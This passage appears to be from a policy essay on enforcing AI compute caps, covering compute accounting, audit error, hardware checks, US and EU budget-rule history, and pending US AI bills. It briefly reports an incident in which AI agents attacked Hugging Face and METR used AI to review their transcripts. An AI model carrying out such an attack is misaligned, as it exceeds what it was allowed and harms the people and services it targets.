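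Near the cap, such choices can decide whether a company has complied. Suppose a company uses 14 per cent of its compute for capabilities research and 2 per cent for customer work that feeds back into training, and leaves 7 per cent idle. It complies if the rule counts only the research, as a share of all its compute. Adding the customer work puts it at 16 per cent. Excluding idle chips from the total instead puts it at 14/93, or just over 15 per cent, and making both changes puts it at 17 per cent. The company has told the truth in every case, so the rule needs to set these definitions before anyone has a result to defend.

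Lifland and colleagues had suggested a way around the classification problem in August. Companies would have to use a minimum share of compute, for example 70 per cent, to serve customers, and another minimum, such as 25 per cent, for safety research that they publish in full. Auditors would only check that a company had released the code and outputs, not decide whether a project was really about safety. Companies would be reluctant to label their best commercial research as safety research, because they would have to publish it. But the proposal allows "limited exceptions" to publication, and somebody would have to decide when to grant them. The example minimums also leave only 5 per cent for everything else, which is less than the idle share in Larsen and Dean's example, so the treatment of idle chips would matter a good deal here too.

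### Publishing and checking the figures

Larsen and Dean imagine a disclosure every two weeks. It would include the shares, an explanation of the method, an estimated error rate, a list of discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that aren't capabilities research. The company would pick these projects at random, with larger ones more likely to be chosen.

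If a tenth of the compute in the "other research" category belonged under capabilities, a sample of 30 would have about a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^30) of including at least one misclassified project. If only a fiftieth belonged there, the chance would be 45 per cent. But a reader would still have to recognise the project from its description.

The disclosure would start in the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires. Larsen and Dean want to move it as soon as possible to documents where false statements carry real liability, such as a company's financial reports. They still see a risk that executives will lie, staff will conspire without their leaders' knowledge, or a company will drift into meeting the measure without serving its purpose. But they expect some benefit, because a chief executive who must sign the figures will want to know they are true.

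Auditing comes last, and the standard of checking could vary a lot. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of limited duration up to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A binding cap with fortnightly reports would seem to need something near the top of that scale. According to the same paper, even the best outside assessments of AI today lack features that are standard in more established industries. (Who picks and pays the auditor is a problem of its own.)

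The volume of records will push auditors towards using AI, as Larsen and Dean's procedure already does for classification. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used it to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and a message board of some 1.2 million file fragments. Using AI to read them cost roughly $400,000, and METR's small team had to ask OpenAI to raise its usage limit tenfold. The team finished with doubts about whether its AI had described the agents' behaviour correctly.

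Sorting jobs by purpose is probably easier than reconstructing why hundreds of agents did what they did. But an auditor under VCAD would have to cover a whole company every two weeks, and a company could fairly object to a fine based on an AI system's opinion of its research.

### A cap of 15 per cent and an error of 6

Larsen and Dean argue that the basic procedure isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to defeat the procedure. They think additional measures could let auditors keep the error to about 6 per cent even then.

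Whether the 6 per cent error could hide a violation depends on what it is a percentage of. Suppose a company reports using 14 per cent of its compute for capabilities, under a 15 per cent cap. If the error is 6 percentage points of the company's total compute, the true share could be anywhere from 8 to 20 per cent, and 20 per cent would be a third more than the cap allows. If the error is 6 per cent of the reported figure, the range is only 13.2 to 14.8 per cent, and the company has complied.

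With an error of 6 points and a cap of 15 per cent, the enforcer can be sure of compliance only when a company reports 9 per cent or less, and of a breach only when it reports more than 21 per cent. If every true share from 8 to 20 per cent were equally likely, there would be a 42 per cent chance that a company reporting 14 per cent had broken the cap. But companies have little reason to exaggerate their capabilities research, so most of the error will probably be under-reporting. If the true share were equally likely to fall anywhere from 14 to 20 per cent, the chance of a breach would be 83 per cent.

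If a reported share could be wrong by 6 points, an enforcer that acted only when certain of a violation would in effect raise a 15 per cent cap to 21 per cent, while one that demanded proof of compliance would lower it to 9 per cent. Either policy may be reasonable, but choosing between them after a popular company has reported 17 per cent invites leniency. A legislature could choose beforehand, for instance by applying the cap to the reported share plus the auditor's estimate of the error. The dispute would then be over the size of that estimate, since an auditor who put it at 1 point instead of 6 would clear many more companies.

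Averaging frequent reports reduces random errors. If each report were typically off by 3 points at random, the average of a year's 26 reports would typically be off by only 0.6 points. A wrong chip ratio or a badly drawn category would not average out, because the company would repeat it every fortnight.

### Runs, chips and shares

An enforcer could instead police the size of each training run or the amount of hardware a company holds. It would then not have to judge what research is for, but both approaches raise other questions.

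The compute used in a single run is easy to calculate once everyone agrees where the run begins and ends. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* calls deciding which activities to count a key challenge. For example, under a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, a developer might use 8 × 10^25 to pretrain a model, then 1.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, with another 1 × 10^25 used by an older model to write some of the training text. The total is 8, 9.5 or 10.5 × 10^25, depending on what counts, and only the last figure exceeds the ceiling. A written list of included activities would settle most such cases, but training methods change quickly, so someone would have to keep the list up to date.

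Hardware is the easiest of the three to count, because chips are physical objects that somebody makes, ships and installs. Deciding who controls them takes interpretation. The American rule on overseas data centres, as ChinaTalk describes it, covers companies whose ultimate parents are Chinese and intermediaries that knowingly serve them. Corporate registers may reveal a parent, but investigators have to judge whether an intermediary knew whom it was serving. National totals are rougher still. In April 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that rented foreign chips made up more than a third of China's compute. By November, using a new model of Chinese supply, it put the share at about a fifth.

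A hardware limit also treats a company that serves hospitals the same as one that uses all its compute for research. A cap on the share of compute used for each purpose is more precise, but an enforcer needs a hardware count to check it, because the share is unreliable if the total leaves out some chips. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides the auditor's task into confirming that the visible compute did what the company claims and confirming that there is no other compute out of view.

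| Quantity | What an enforcer can count | What it must interpret |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per run | Operations, or parameters and tokens | Which stages and experiments belong to the run |
| Hardware held | Chips, sites, electricity use | Who controls rented or shared chips; how to compare chip types |
| Share of compute by purpose | Chip-hours per logged job | The purpose of each job; chip ratios; what belongs in the total |

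*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that neither a model's total training FLOP nor the split between training and inference (running a finished model) gives enough protection against covert development. It calls for evidence about individual workloads that is "collision-resistant", meaning that nobody can feasibly produce two different workloads that match the same record. A company could then keep its work confidential but couldn't later claim to have run a different workload. The essay assumes the hardest case, two hostile states with the world's best hackers. A government that polices companies on its own soil can also question employees and search offices, so it could probably manage with less.

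Some rules depend on a model's age instead of an experiment's purpose. Lifland and colleagues suggest letting companies use a model for AI research only once it is, say, nine months old. The enforcer then has to establish when the model finished training, which is much easier than establishing what an experiment was for. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge the compute cap to be about as good as this delay or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. The delay doesn't remove the need for logs, however. Lifland points out that an auditor would still have to make sure that nobody inside the company was running a restricted model, and that the company wasn't bringing in research done by models it had released to customers.

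Lifland and colleagues describe a limit on risk itself, such as less than 1 per cent existential risk a month (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster). They consider this ideal if a government could run it well, because it targets what people fear. But it leaves nearly everything to judgement, which they warn makes it less robust to a malicious or incompetent government. By contrast, they think a temporary pause that required companies to use all their compute for customers would be relatively simple to enforce, and that the US government could order pacing today with little preparation. An enforcer has the least room to hide leniency under the bluntest of these rules.

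### Registries, inspections and hardware checks

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes two broad ways to verify compute through hardware: controlling where chips go and changing how they are made.

A chip registry would record who holds each advanced chip and where. It would need no new technology, and parts of it already exist. Under the November rule, exporters need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, but shipments to buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports them monthly. A government could build on those reports, but it would have to rely on owners to declare chips they already held. A registry also can't show what anyone used a chip for.

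Inspectors could visit data centres now if the law allowed it. They could count racks, compare serial numbers with the registry, and check whether the electricity bill was plausible for the declared number of chips. Large sites are hard to hide because they need so much power and cooling. An inspection would give the auditor a total that doesn't come from the company, but it wouldn't show whether the machines were serving customers or running experiments. Inspectors would need the logs, or embedded evaluators who can see the work, to determine that.

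Under the American rule, the government also treats any data centre that doesn't answer questions about its customers as potentially in violation. A compute cap could go further and count every unexplained chip-hour as capabilities research. A company that reported 14 per cent and couldn't account for another 3 per cent would be at 17 per cent, and nobody would have to decide whether its excuse was convincing. This would be harsh on a company with an honest gap in its records, but it would also give companies a strong reason to keep good records.

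Hardware mechanisms could eventually do some of the measuring without relying on a company's software. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a separate "guarantee processor", inside a secure enclosure, that checks what an AI chip does. Manufacturers could build it in or add it to existing equipment. One worked example is counting FLOP across many chips at once, which a ceiling on training runs would require. The design also includes a process for updating the guarantees. Such a process is probably unavoidable, but whoever controls it could loosen the limit, so an enforcer would still have discretion.

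A limit that starts in 2027 should not rely on these mechanisms. In 2026 IFP, an American think tank, recommended building a "fully verifiable data center" and setting up government research programmes on AI verification. There would be less need for either if the technology were ready. For now, an enforcer could use sales records, inspections, company logs, auditors and whatever employees were willing to report.

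### When less compute is enough

Limits on compute also affect how fast algorithms improve, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which take chips. A better algorithm lets a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations.

A ceiling on training runs doesn't restrict most of those experiments. Lifland calls the likely result a "software overhang", in which improvements accumulate unused while large runs are delayed. Capabilities could jump suddenly once the enforcer approves a run, and in the meantime other developers could steal the ideas or learn them in other ways. A cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research also slows the experiments, which is the main reason Lifland prefers it to only delaying training runs.

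How much a cap would slow companies is uncertain. Going from 64 to 15 per cent would remove about three quarters of a company's research compute, but progress would probably slow by less than that because, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes, each step up in capability multiplies the compute needed. If each step took ten times as much compute as the last, this cut would set a company back about 0.6 of a step. The loss would also shrink as the company bought chips. If its stock doubled every year, its research compute would return to the old level in a little over two years. Larsen and Dean's estimate of a one-year delay doesn't seem unreasonable given these figures, but there is no experience of such a cap to test it against.

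If algorithms keep improving, a fixed compute limit eventually becomes unenforceable, because a dangerous model takes so little compute that more people can build one than an enforcer can watch. Suppose that training such a model takes 10^26 FLOP today, or about 100,000 H100s for a month, and that the requirement falls by two-thirds every year. After four years it would be about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. A cluster of 760 H100s, the size at which the American licensing rule begins, could finish that in about seven weeks. The enforcer would then have to watch everyone with a medium-sized data centre instead of a handful of companies.

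The rate in this example is an assumption, and the date of the breaking point depends heavily on it. If the figure halved each year instead of falling to a third, the same drop would take more than six years. Faster chips would bring the date forward. A cap on capabilities research at the leading companies might push it back, though it wouldn't stop universities or foreign laboratories from making their own discoveries.

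The enforcer could respond by lowering the ceiling each year, but it would eventually cover weather forecasters, drug companies and university laboratories, most of which would have a sympathetic case for an exemption.

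## Do legislatures enforce the limits they set?

No legislature has had to punish anyone for exceeding a compute limit, but several have had to act on limits on government borrowing. Enforcing either kind of limit means comparing a measured quantity with a number in the law and doing something unpopular if the quantity is too high. The United States Congress and the finance ministers of the European Union have both repeatedly had to decide whether to enforce a borrowing limit.

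### Gramm-Rudman-Hollings

In 1985 the US federal deficit reached $212 billion. Congress and President Reagan could not agree on how to reduce it, but they did agree on a timetable. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act set a maximum deficit of $171.9 billion for fiscal year 1986 and lowered it in steps to zero in 1991. If the forecast deficit was too far above the target, the president had to make across-the-board spending cuts, known as a sequester, half of them to defence. Social Security and many other programmes were exempt, so the cuts to the rest would be deeper.

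Even the law's sponsors did not want the cuts to happen. *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (Congressional Research Service, 2011) quotes Phil Gramm, who later told a Senate committee that the aim was to "have the threat of the sequester force compromise and action". The sponsors tried to make the threat believable by taking the decision away from politicians. The president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and Congress's Congressional Budget Office (CBO) would each forecast the deficit. The Comptroller General, who headed the government's audit office, would then report the cuts required, and the president had to order exactly those.

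A congressman who had voted against the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings deficit act of 1985 sued within hours of its signing. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), seven of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that the Comptroller General could not decide the spending cuts the act required. The Court reasoned that Congress controlled him because it could remove him for reasons as loose as "inefficiency", and that the Constitution lets Congress make laws but not carry them out. By the same reasoning, Congress could set a compute limit but could not give the power to punish violators to an official it can dismiss.

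Congress had prepared for this ruling by providing that both chambers would vote on the cuts themselves if the courts struck down the trigger. They promptly confirmed the cuts for 1986, which Reagan had ordered in February. For 1988 they would have had to vote for new cuts, because the forecast deficit was $45.4 billion above the target. They put off the vote and changed the law in September 1987. They raised the 1988 target from $108 billion to $144 billion, moved the deadline for a balanced budget from 1991 to 1993, and gave control of the trigger to the director of OMB, who works for the president.

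The Congressional Research Service's *Sequestration Procedures Under the 1985 Balanced Budget Act* follows each cut from the order to its outcome:

| Fiscal year | Target | Automatic cut | What happened to the cut | Actual deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $171.9bn | $11.7bn | Kept in full | $221.2bn |
| 1987 | $144bn | None required | – | About $149bn |
| 1988 | $144bn (first $108bn) | $20.0bn | Replaced by a budget deal | $155.1bn |
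| 1989 | $136bn (first $72bn) | None required | – | About $153bn |
| 1990 | $100bn (first $36bn) | $16.1bn | Reduced to $4.55bn | $220.4bn |

The government missed its target every year, even after Congress had raised the targets, partly because the law based cuts on the forecast deficit rather than the actual one. Under the original rules, officials assessed the forecast only once a year, in August. Selling an asset or delaying a payment could bring it under the limit without lasting effect. For 1989, the forecast was half a billion dollars below the level that would have triggered cuts, but the deficit ended up about $17 billion over the target. Companies could manipulate a compute limit based on planned chip use in the same way, so the limit should apply to the hours they have already logged.

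The threat of cuts failed in 1990. By October, OMB was forecasting a deficit of $147.3 billion for the coming year against a target of $64 billion, so the law required cuts of 34.7 per cent to defence and 31.6 per cent to other non-exempt programmes. Few politicians of either party could have defended these cuts to voters. Congress suspended the order to make them for some weeks and then cancelled it, as part of a plan to reduce deficits by $500 billion over five years.

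This looks like the pattern in the earlier worked example, where the agency imposed large fines less often than small ones. The $11.7 billion cut survived, the $16.1 billion cut shrank by almost three quarters, and Congress replaced the $20 billion and $83 billion cuts. But these are only four cases, and the deals that replaced the two largest cuts also saved money. The 1987 deal aimed to save $30 billion in its first year, more than the cuts would have, so Gramm's threat achieved roughly what he wanted in that case.

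### Pay as you go

The 1990 law changed what counted as a breach. Under the old targets, a recession could put Congress in violation even if it passed no new laws. The new law capped the spending that Congress approves each year and required it to pay for any new tax cuts or benefits, so Congress could comply by not passing bills that would break either rule.

The first penalties under the caps were small. A drafting error triggered a cut of $191 million, which Congress later rescinded, and a second cut took $13 from every million dollars in the affected accounts. From 1992 to 1999 no cut was necessary, though the rule was only partly responsible, because restraint is easier in a boom. The restraint didn't last once the budget was in surplus. In 2000 Congress blocked two cuts, of $6.8 billion and $10.5 billion. In 2002 it set the pay-as-you-go balance to zero, which in effect ended the scheme.

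Congress tried again in 2010 with the current pay-as-you-go law. OMB keeps two running totals, or scorecards, of what new laws add to the deficit. One averages the cost over five years and the other over ten. A law that costs $10 billion over five years and $40 billion over ten adds $2 billion a year to the first and $4 billion a year to the second. If either total shows a cost at the end of the session, the president must order cuts to cover the larger one.

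The Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act requires the president to order spending cuts if its scorecards show that new laws have added to the deficit, but no president has ever had to. The Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026) counts 82 measures between 2010 and 2025 whose costs Congress kept off the scorecards wholly or in part. Another five laws reset the scorecards to zero, although one of those, in 2018, erased a net saving. Together they removed about $17 trillion from the ten-year total. Some of that was emergency spending, including much of the pandemic response, which most people would probably excuse. It is harder to excuse the exemption for the 2017 tax cuts, which Congress enacted before the tax cuts themselves.

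The largest cancellation came in 2025. CBO (2025) estimated that new legislation would require cuts of $415 billion in fiscal year 2026, with only $45 billion coming from Medicare, the health programme for older people, because the law limits how much Medicare can lose. Congress then set the scorecards to zero in a bill to fund the government. The tax and spending law behind most of the cost had needed only a simple majority in the Senate, but cancelling the penalty took 60 votes. According to the Washington Examiner's *Congress used government funding bill to ‘erase’ $3.4 trillion in deficits*, Romina Boccia of the Cato Institute thinks the provision was in the funding bill for exactly that reason. (OMB's final count for the year was higher than the headline, at $4.4 trillion over ten years.)

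Republicans had fewer than 60 senators, so they needed Democratic votes to avoid the consequences of their own law. They got them partly because the bill also ended a government shutdown. The penalty would also have hurt both parties' voters and fallen on programmes that had nothing to do with the breach.

Congress had done the same thing a year earlier. OMB (2025) reported that no cuts were necessary for 2025 because a law had set both balances to zero. Early in 2026, Congress again exempted a large spending law (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

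One set of automatic cuts has survived. A 2011 law required cuts if Congress failed to agree on other savings. Congress failed, the cuts began, and later laws have extended them through fiscal year 2032, according to the Congressional Research Service. These cuts have two advantages over the pay-as-you-go penalty. They are already in effect, so Congress would have to find money to stop them, and extending them by a year produces savings that can offset new spending on paper. Similarly, if a compute limit reduced a violator's chip allowance by a few per cent every month until the violator complied, somebody would have to defend a decision to lift the penalty.

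### Ministers judging ministers

Under the EU's Stability and Growth Pact, governments judge one another's budgets. Humphery-Jenner explains in *Balanced Budget Rules and Expenditure Limits* that member states may not run deficits above 3 per cent of GDP or have public debt above 60 per cent. The European Commission, the EU's executive, monitors the budgets and proposes action, and the Council, where their finance ministers sit, votes on it.

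In November 2003 the European Commission wanted to step up proceedings against Germany and France, which were both over the EU's deficit limit of 3 per cent of GDP. Its proposals did not get enough votes from ministers in the Council, who instead adopted their own conclusions putting the proceedings on hold. The Commission sued. In Case C-27/04, the EU's Court of Justice annulled those conclusions in 2004 because the Council had not followed the required procedure, but it would not treat the failed vote as a decision it could annul. Ministers could therefore still spare a government by failing to agree. In 2005 the governments loosened the Stability and Growth Pact.

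The ministers have reasons to be lenient. A minister who votes to punish France this year may want France's vote in three years, when his own country is in recession. Even a minister with a healthy budget has other business with Germany and France and may not want to lose their goodwill by voting for a fine.

A 2011 reform tried to make fines harder to block by reversing the vote on them. Suppose there are ten equal votes and it takes seven to pass anything. Under the old rule, the Council had to approve a fine, so an accused government needed four votes to block it. Under the new rule, the fine the Commission proposes takes effect unless the Council rejects it, so the government needs seven.

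The reversed vote only helps if the Commission proposes a fine. In 2016, after the Council found that Spain and Portugal had done too little about their deficits, the Commission recommended fines of zero, and the Council agreed. The reform made it harder for ministers to forgive a violator, but the Commission could still do so on its own, and it has to work with the same governments every day.

Since the pact changed again in 2024, each country has followed its own spending path over several years, which it works out with the Commission. That probably suits countries with very different debts better than a common target did, but it also leaves more to negotiation. More recently, the EU has let governments exceed their paths to spend more on defence. With a war in Ukraine, a rule that forbade this would probably not have lasted. At least governments obtain this exception before they spend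 the money, when the EU can still refuse.

The ministers in the Council know they may be judged next, and Congress was judging itself. Both could also rewrite the rule, which is more convenient than excusing a violation because no violation remains. After Congress raised its deficit limit in September 1987, for example, a deficit of $140 billion in 1988 would have complied with the law.

### Some restraint without punishment

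A penalty that nobody imposes can still have some effect. *Congress to Wipe $3.4 Trillion from PAYGO Scorecard*, from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), claims that the pay-as-you-go law kept many deficit-financed bills from being considered, even though its cuts never took effect. The CRFB campaigns for lower deficits, and bills that nobody brought forward are hard to count, but the claim is plausible. A sponsor whose bill adds to the scorecard has to ask colleagues for an exemption as well as their votes, and some sponsors won't bother.

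To avoid automatic cuts in 1987, Congress passed laws that lowered the forecast deficit from above the trigger to $3 billion below it, and the actual deficit that year was only about $5 billion over target. The threat of cuts in 1990 helped produce the $500 billion deficit-reduction plan. The deadlines forced politicians to make choices, though some of the savings might have happened anyway, since many of them were worried about deficits.

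Humphery-Jenner goes further and argues that limits can work with no legal force whatever. Australian states have targets for spending and balanced budgets that don't bind anyone, and he considers the results largely positive because both main parties support them. He mentions a governing party that broke prudent spending limits and saw its support fall from 55 to 23 per cent of voters. A party can lose voters for many reasons, so this is weak evidence. Where the parties disagree, he prefers a statute, because it gives a careful party something to hold against a careless one. (American states often put such rules in their constitutions, where judges get involved, and some countries have independent fiscal councils to point out breaches.)

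All this restraint depends on politicians not wanting to be seen breaking a rule. A developer that stood to gain $2 billion by exceeding its compute limit would probably show less restraint.

### From budgets to AI

Congress doesn't train frontier models, so enforcing AI limits would mean punishing someone else. That removes what was the strongest motive for leniency in the budget cases, but lawmakers could still go easy on a company because of jobs in their districts, donations, or software the government relies on. They would also keep the power to change the rule.

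The EU used that power in July 2026, when it postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. They will now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. No company had yet broken them, so the delay didn't excuse a violator. Still, it gave companies that hadn't prepared the same relief as escaping a fine for a violation, and it gave no benefit to companies for having prepared. The delay doesn't apply to the training of frontier models, which the EU's AI Office supervises under separate provisions.

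In one exit poll from the US elections of November 2026, 56 per cent of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Congress may well write a strict law while voters are this concerned about AI. Enforcing it would be harder than passing it if, a few years later, voters had lost interest and a popular company had exceeded its limit.

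The bill with the best-placed sponsor is the U.S. House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat who will join the House leadership in January, introduced in July with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. It would require large developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train. If the operator offers a system to others, the system must also have earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days and would face fines of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

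The Secretary of Homeland Security would enforce the bill described in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The Secretary could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. But the Secretary could also decline to issue an order, and the largest fines apply only when a company defies one. The Secretary would also update the definitions of who and what the law covers every year, so an administration that didn't want to punish a company might be able to change the definitions to exclude it. The bill also might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which Lieu's office gives as a reason for the bill. It excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that developers offer to others. Broadband Breakfast points out that the attack began inside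 a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

The kill switch bill contains no compute limit, but Senator Sanders and Representative Casar's bill to ban superintelligence may have a temporary one. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator was working. Landes writes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, a figure the EU uses as a reporting threshold. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose a cabinet-level agency to enforce the ban and oversee the destruction of any superintelligent system. Individuals could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves them.

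Like the cuts of 1990, these penalties may be too severe for anyone to impose, at least on a popular company that trained a model 5 per cent over the limit. The bill defines superintelligence partly by the ability to overthrow a government, and it is hard to call any penalty excessive for a system that could really do that. But by then, stopping the system would be more urgent than punishing its makers.

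### Getting past a veto

Before the elections, President Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority, as Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, recalls. They lost both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the Democrats' lead at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, sets out the votes an AI bill would need. If every Democrat supports it, the sums are:

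| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 of 44 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 of 44 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 of 173 |

Finding four Republican senators seems quite possible. Wiblin names Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn as three who have already led on AI. Finding eleven would be harder, and he doubts that a large enough majority exists for rules that would really slow development. There might be one for milder measures, such as kill switches, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. A bill that needs more Republican votes is likely to have weaker penalties.

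Congress could also get AI rules past the president by attaching them to a bill he can hardly refuse, such as the annual defence bill or one that funds the government. Wiblin suggests using such a bill to fund the federal body that would probably regulate AI. But Congress has also used funding bills to wipe the pay-as-you-go scorecards. If a compute limit became law this way, a later Congress could waive it the same way, probably deep in a long bill and with little debate.

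If Congress overrode the veto, the president would still be in charge of enforcement. He could dismiss the Secretary of Homeland Security or the head of a new cabinet agency, and under *Bowsher*, Congress can't keep that power for itself. The Senate could refuse to confirm a nominee it thought too soft, and committees could make company staff answer questions under oath. Wiblin would like the committees to ask which models the companies are training and how much compute they use, which would help with measurement but wouldn't make anyone impose a fine.

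Trump's administration would not necessarily overlook everything. In June 2026 it told Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models over security concerns, and Anthropic suspended them for everyone. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) reports that the government lifted the restrictions within three weeks, except for foreign organisations' access to one of the models. Also in June, Trump signed an order that lets the government examine new frontier models before release. Participation is voluntary, and the review period fell from 90 days in the draft to 30 after companies complained. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump encourages "self-policing". A company could reasonably expect such a government to act quickly against a threat to national security but to be quite patient about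 the use of too many chips.

So it matters whether states may enforce limits of their own. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. This is called preemption, and it needs little government enforcement because a developer can sue to block a state law that conflicts with the federal one. On 19 November Trahan proposed turning the bill into a federal floor, which would override weaker state laws and keep stricter ones. Lieu is also drafting a bill with a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast.

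Amodei also wants states to be largely free to adopt stronger protections. But Common Dreams reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, objected on social media that the only bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October. The draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Under a law like that, a developer that exceeded a safe limit would have little to fear from the states and would have to persuade only one federal administration not to penalize it.

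## Are courts stricter?

A judge has fewer reasons than a legislator to excuse a violator, because she did not overspend, usually can't rewrite the limit, and doesn't need the violator's vote next year. But that doesn't give her a reason to be strict. In *Bowsher v. Synar* and Case C-27/04, the judges ruled only on who may decide about a penalty and by what procedure.

American states offer a better test. All except Vermont have some legal limit on deficits in the general fund, which pays for most ordinary spending, and the states choose their senior judges in different ways.

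### Elected and appointed judges

Bohn and Inman (1996), in *Balanced Budget Rules and Public Deficits*, compared the budgets of 47 US states from 1970 to 1991. Some states required only a balanced plan at the beginning of the year, while others required the accounts to balance at the end. The states also differed in whether the rule was in the constitution or an ordinary statute, and in whether voters elected the supreme court or politicians appointed it.

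Bohn and Inman estimated how a state's general-fund surplus varied with these features. Only an end-of-year rule in the state constitution, enforced by an independently elected supreme court, had a significant effect. Rules that applied only to the budget plan did not significantly restrain deficits, nor did statutory rules or constitutional rules under an appointed court. States with the effective combination built up surpluses by cutting spending, not by raising taxes, and saved the money in a "rainy day" fund. Bohn and Inman found little sign that these states had moved their deficits into other accounts.

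Robert Inman estimated the size of these effects in a related paper, summarised in the US National Bureau of Economic Research's *Balanced Budget Rules Work Only if Strictly Interpreted and Enforced*. An end-of-year rule improved a state's balance by about $100 per resident, or 6 per cent of the average budget, and cut the chance of a year-end deficit from one in four to one in ten. Among the 36 states whose supreme court was responsible for enforcing such a rule, surpluses averaged $96 per resident lower in the 15 with appointed courts than in the 21 with elected ones. Inman also estimated, more tentatively, that constitutional rules were worth $55 per resident more than statutory ones.

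If these figures are right, a budget rule loses most of its effect when the court is appointed. But states rarely change their budget rules or the way they choose judges, so the evidence comes mainly from comparing different states. Voters who distrust politicians may want strict rules, elected judges and thrifty governors. The comparison would then attribute to the courts thrift that came from the voters, and 36 states are too few to separate the two influences with much confidence.

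### Rules that almost nobody took to court

Another problem is that the courts hardly enforced the rules. Kelemen and Teo (2014), in *U.S. politicians adhere to balanced budget rules*, point out that states have had these rules since the 1840s, but no court found a state in breach of its constitution's rule until 2004. So neither kind of court had found a breach during the period Bohn and Inman studied.

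Kelemen and Teo think that politicians obey because they fear the bond markets. Investors who hold a state's bonds want to sell before others do, so they need to guess what would make the others sell. If the state breaks a clear rule, they expect one another to demand higher interest, and so they all do. The rule has to be clear for this to work, but a court doesn't have to enforce it. Evidence from credit ratings fits this explanation. Good Authority, a political science website, reports that states with clear, strict rules tend to have higher ratings, while states with strict but unclear rules tend to have lower ones.

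It is hard to explain the lack of rulings against states entirely by the usual defence of the courts, that the threat of a ruling is enough to prevent deficits. On Inman's own figures, if a tenth of budgets ended in deficit in all 36 states over 22 years, there were about 80 deficits without one ruling against a state. Some were probably the small deficits that courts tolerate in very bad years, but a governor who knew this record still had little reason to fear a judge.

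Both accounts could be partly true. An end-of-year rule is clearer than one about plans, because the final deficit is recorded in the accounts while a planned one depends on forecasts. So Bohn and Inman's finding about timing also supports the bond-market theory. An independent court might also reassure investors without hearing a case, if they trust it to stop the legislature from redefining "balanced". That would explain the $96 gap, though neither study tests it.

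If bond markets are the main enforcers of state budget limits, the evidence from states is less encouraging for compute limits. Bondholders face more risk when a state borrows too much, but shareholders may gain when a developer trains a larger model than the law allows. Courts would have to punish breaches of compute limits themselves, which state courts have almost never done with budgets.

### Elected judges and AI companies

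Inman attributes the $96 to elected judges being more independent of the politicians who wanted to borrow. In a compute case, leniency would instead benefit the company, its investors and employees, and any government that depends on their taxes. Being elected doesn't protect a judge from voters who work for the company or from the company's donations to her opponent.

Those interests can be large, as they are in California. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn the state's deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus. Both companies have their headquarters in San Francisco, where trial judges answer to the city's voters. A judge in rural Highlands County, Florida, would face less of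 this pressure, but she might be strict for the bad reason that a Californian company has no votes there.

Elected judges, like members of Congress, might become less strict once voters lose interest in AI. Secure tenure seems a better protection. Federal judges are political appointees, but they serve for life and Congress can't cut their pay. Some appointed state judges need politicians to reappoint them, so Inman's figure is weak evidence of how a federal judge would treat a popular developer.

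### A German budget and two British climate plans

Germany's constitutional judges are also chosen by politicians, but they serve one non-renewable twelve-year term. In 2023 they made one of the strictest budget rulings anywhere.

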